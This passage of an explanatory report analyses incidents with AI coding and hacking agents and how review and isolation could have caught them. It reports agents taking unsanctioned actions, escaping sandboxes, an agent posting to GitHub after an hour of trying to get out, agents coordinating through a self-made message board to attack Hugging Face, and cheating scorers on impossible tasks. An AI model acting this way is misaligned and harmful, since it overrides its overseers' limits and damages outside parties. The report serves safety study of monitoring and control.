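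About 8 per cent of runs contained an unsanctioned action, and those runs averaged nearly two each. This rate is more useful than a single dramatic case because it includes the runs in which nothing went wrong. But it comes from hacking tests, which push agents to look for ways around barriers, and an ordinary coding loop could have a much lower rate.

The clustering matters to anyone who reviews only a sample of runs. A person who read 10 of the 122 runs, chosen at random, would have about a 41 per cent chance of seeing none of the 10 that mattered. Someone who read 40 would very probably see at least one, but would still miss most of the others.

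### Would more frequent review have helped?

The answer depends on what the people who looked could have done:

| Run | Who noticed the problems | Likely effect of more frequent review |
|---|---|---|
| Bun translation | Sumner, while the loops ran | Small, because he was already reading the output, though he might have found the temporary number |
| C compiler | Carlini, while the loops ran | He might have seen broken features sooner, but the model's limits would have remained |
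| Cursor's projects | Cursor's engineers, who replaced the first design | Unclear |
| Post to GitHub | OpenAI, once the post was public | Large, if somebody had looked during the hour before it |
| Hugging Face attack | OpenAI's staff in part, then Hugging Face | Small, unless the reviewers had also stopped the tests |

In the GitHub case, the model spent an hour trying to get out. A check at any point in that hour by a person who knew about the Slack instruction could have prevented the post, but even a careful review at the end of the run would have come too late.

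People at OpenAI did look in June and July, and they found the message board two weeks before the attack and a compromised internal service six days before it. But the leaders responsible for incidents didn't understand what the messages between agents meant, and the tests resumed. A daily report would have given them more detail about the same activity, but they might still have judged it tolerable. They needed a rule set in advance, such as stopping the test if an agent breaks out of its restrictions and not resuming until someone understands how it did so.

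Sumner's reviews were effective for a similar reason. He knew what a good translation looked like, he could change the loop immediately, and nothing reached Bun's users until he merged it. The loop produced far more output than he could read, but he used what he read to improve the process that produced the rest.

### How much of this comes from self-prompting?

Agents in the successful projects, including Sumner's 64, also ran for days on tasks and comments that other models had written, but they weren't dangerous. This suggests that model-written instructions alone aren't enough to cause an attack. The two cases also differed in several ways.

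One difference was that Sumner's agents could succeed honestly, because the old version of Bun already passed every test they had to pass, while many ExploitGym agents couldn't. Tasks that no model had ever solved made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. Giving agents an impossible task and no acceptable way to give up seems to push them strongly towards cheating.

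Network access also mattered. Carlini's agents had no internet connection, whereas OpenAI's could reach a shared service whose weaknesses gave them a route to the internet. With better isolation, the ExploitGym agents might have wasted a lot of computing time on their scorer without reaching Hugging Face.

OpenAI also blames training. It found cases in which a model had received a reward after breaking out of its assigned environment to finish a task, which would have encouraged it to do so again. Such behaviour became more common over one training run that contributed to the research model. Agents had also learned during training to leave each other messages through improvised channels. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on OpenAI's analysis of its own records. OpenAI and the outside investigators had agreed that their inquiry wouldn't cover how the behaviour arose during training.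 According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full inquiry could take weeks or months and should examine whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour.

Self-prompting contributed in two ways. It gave the agents time, and OpenAI found that those allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the message board. It also let one agent pass a bad idea to another as a task. Over 90 per cent of the 533 agents already established on the board joined the attack soon after it began, and most of them would probably not have thought of it alone. But the agents, not the harness, had created the channel they used to prompt each other, so a company could ban self-prompting loops and still face the same problem whenever its agents shared a service.

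The software around the model may matter more than any of this. After the incident, OpenAI tested how often models would break into systems outside their task during ExploitGym. With the harness and standing instructions that Codex customers get, the rate could fall to less than 1 per cent of the rate with the simpler research set-up. OpenAI also found that having a second model review risky actions before they run would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in each run OpenAI tested. Neither safeguard requires a person to read more. However, OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary, and it designed them after learning what the agents had done.
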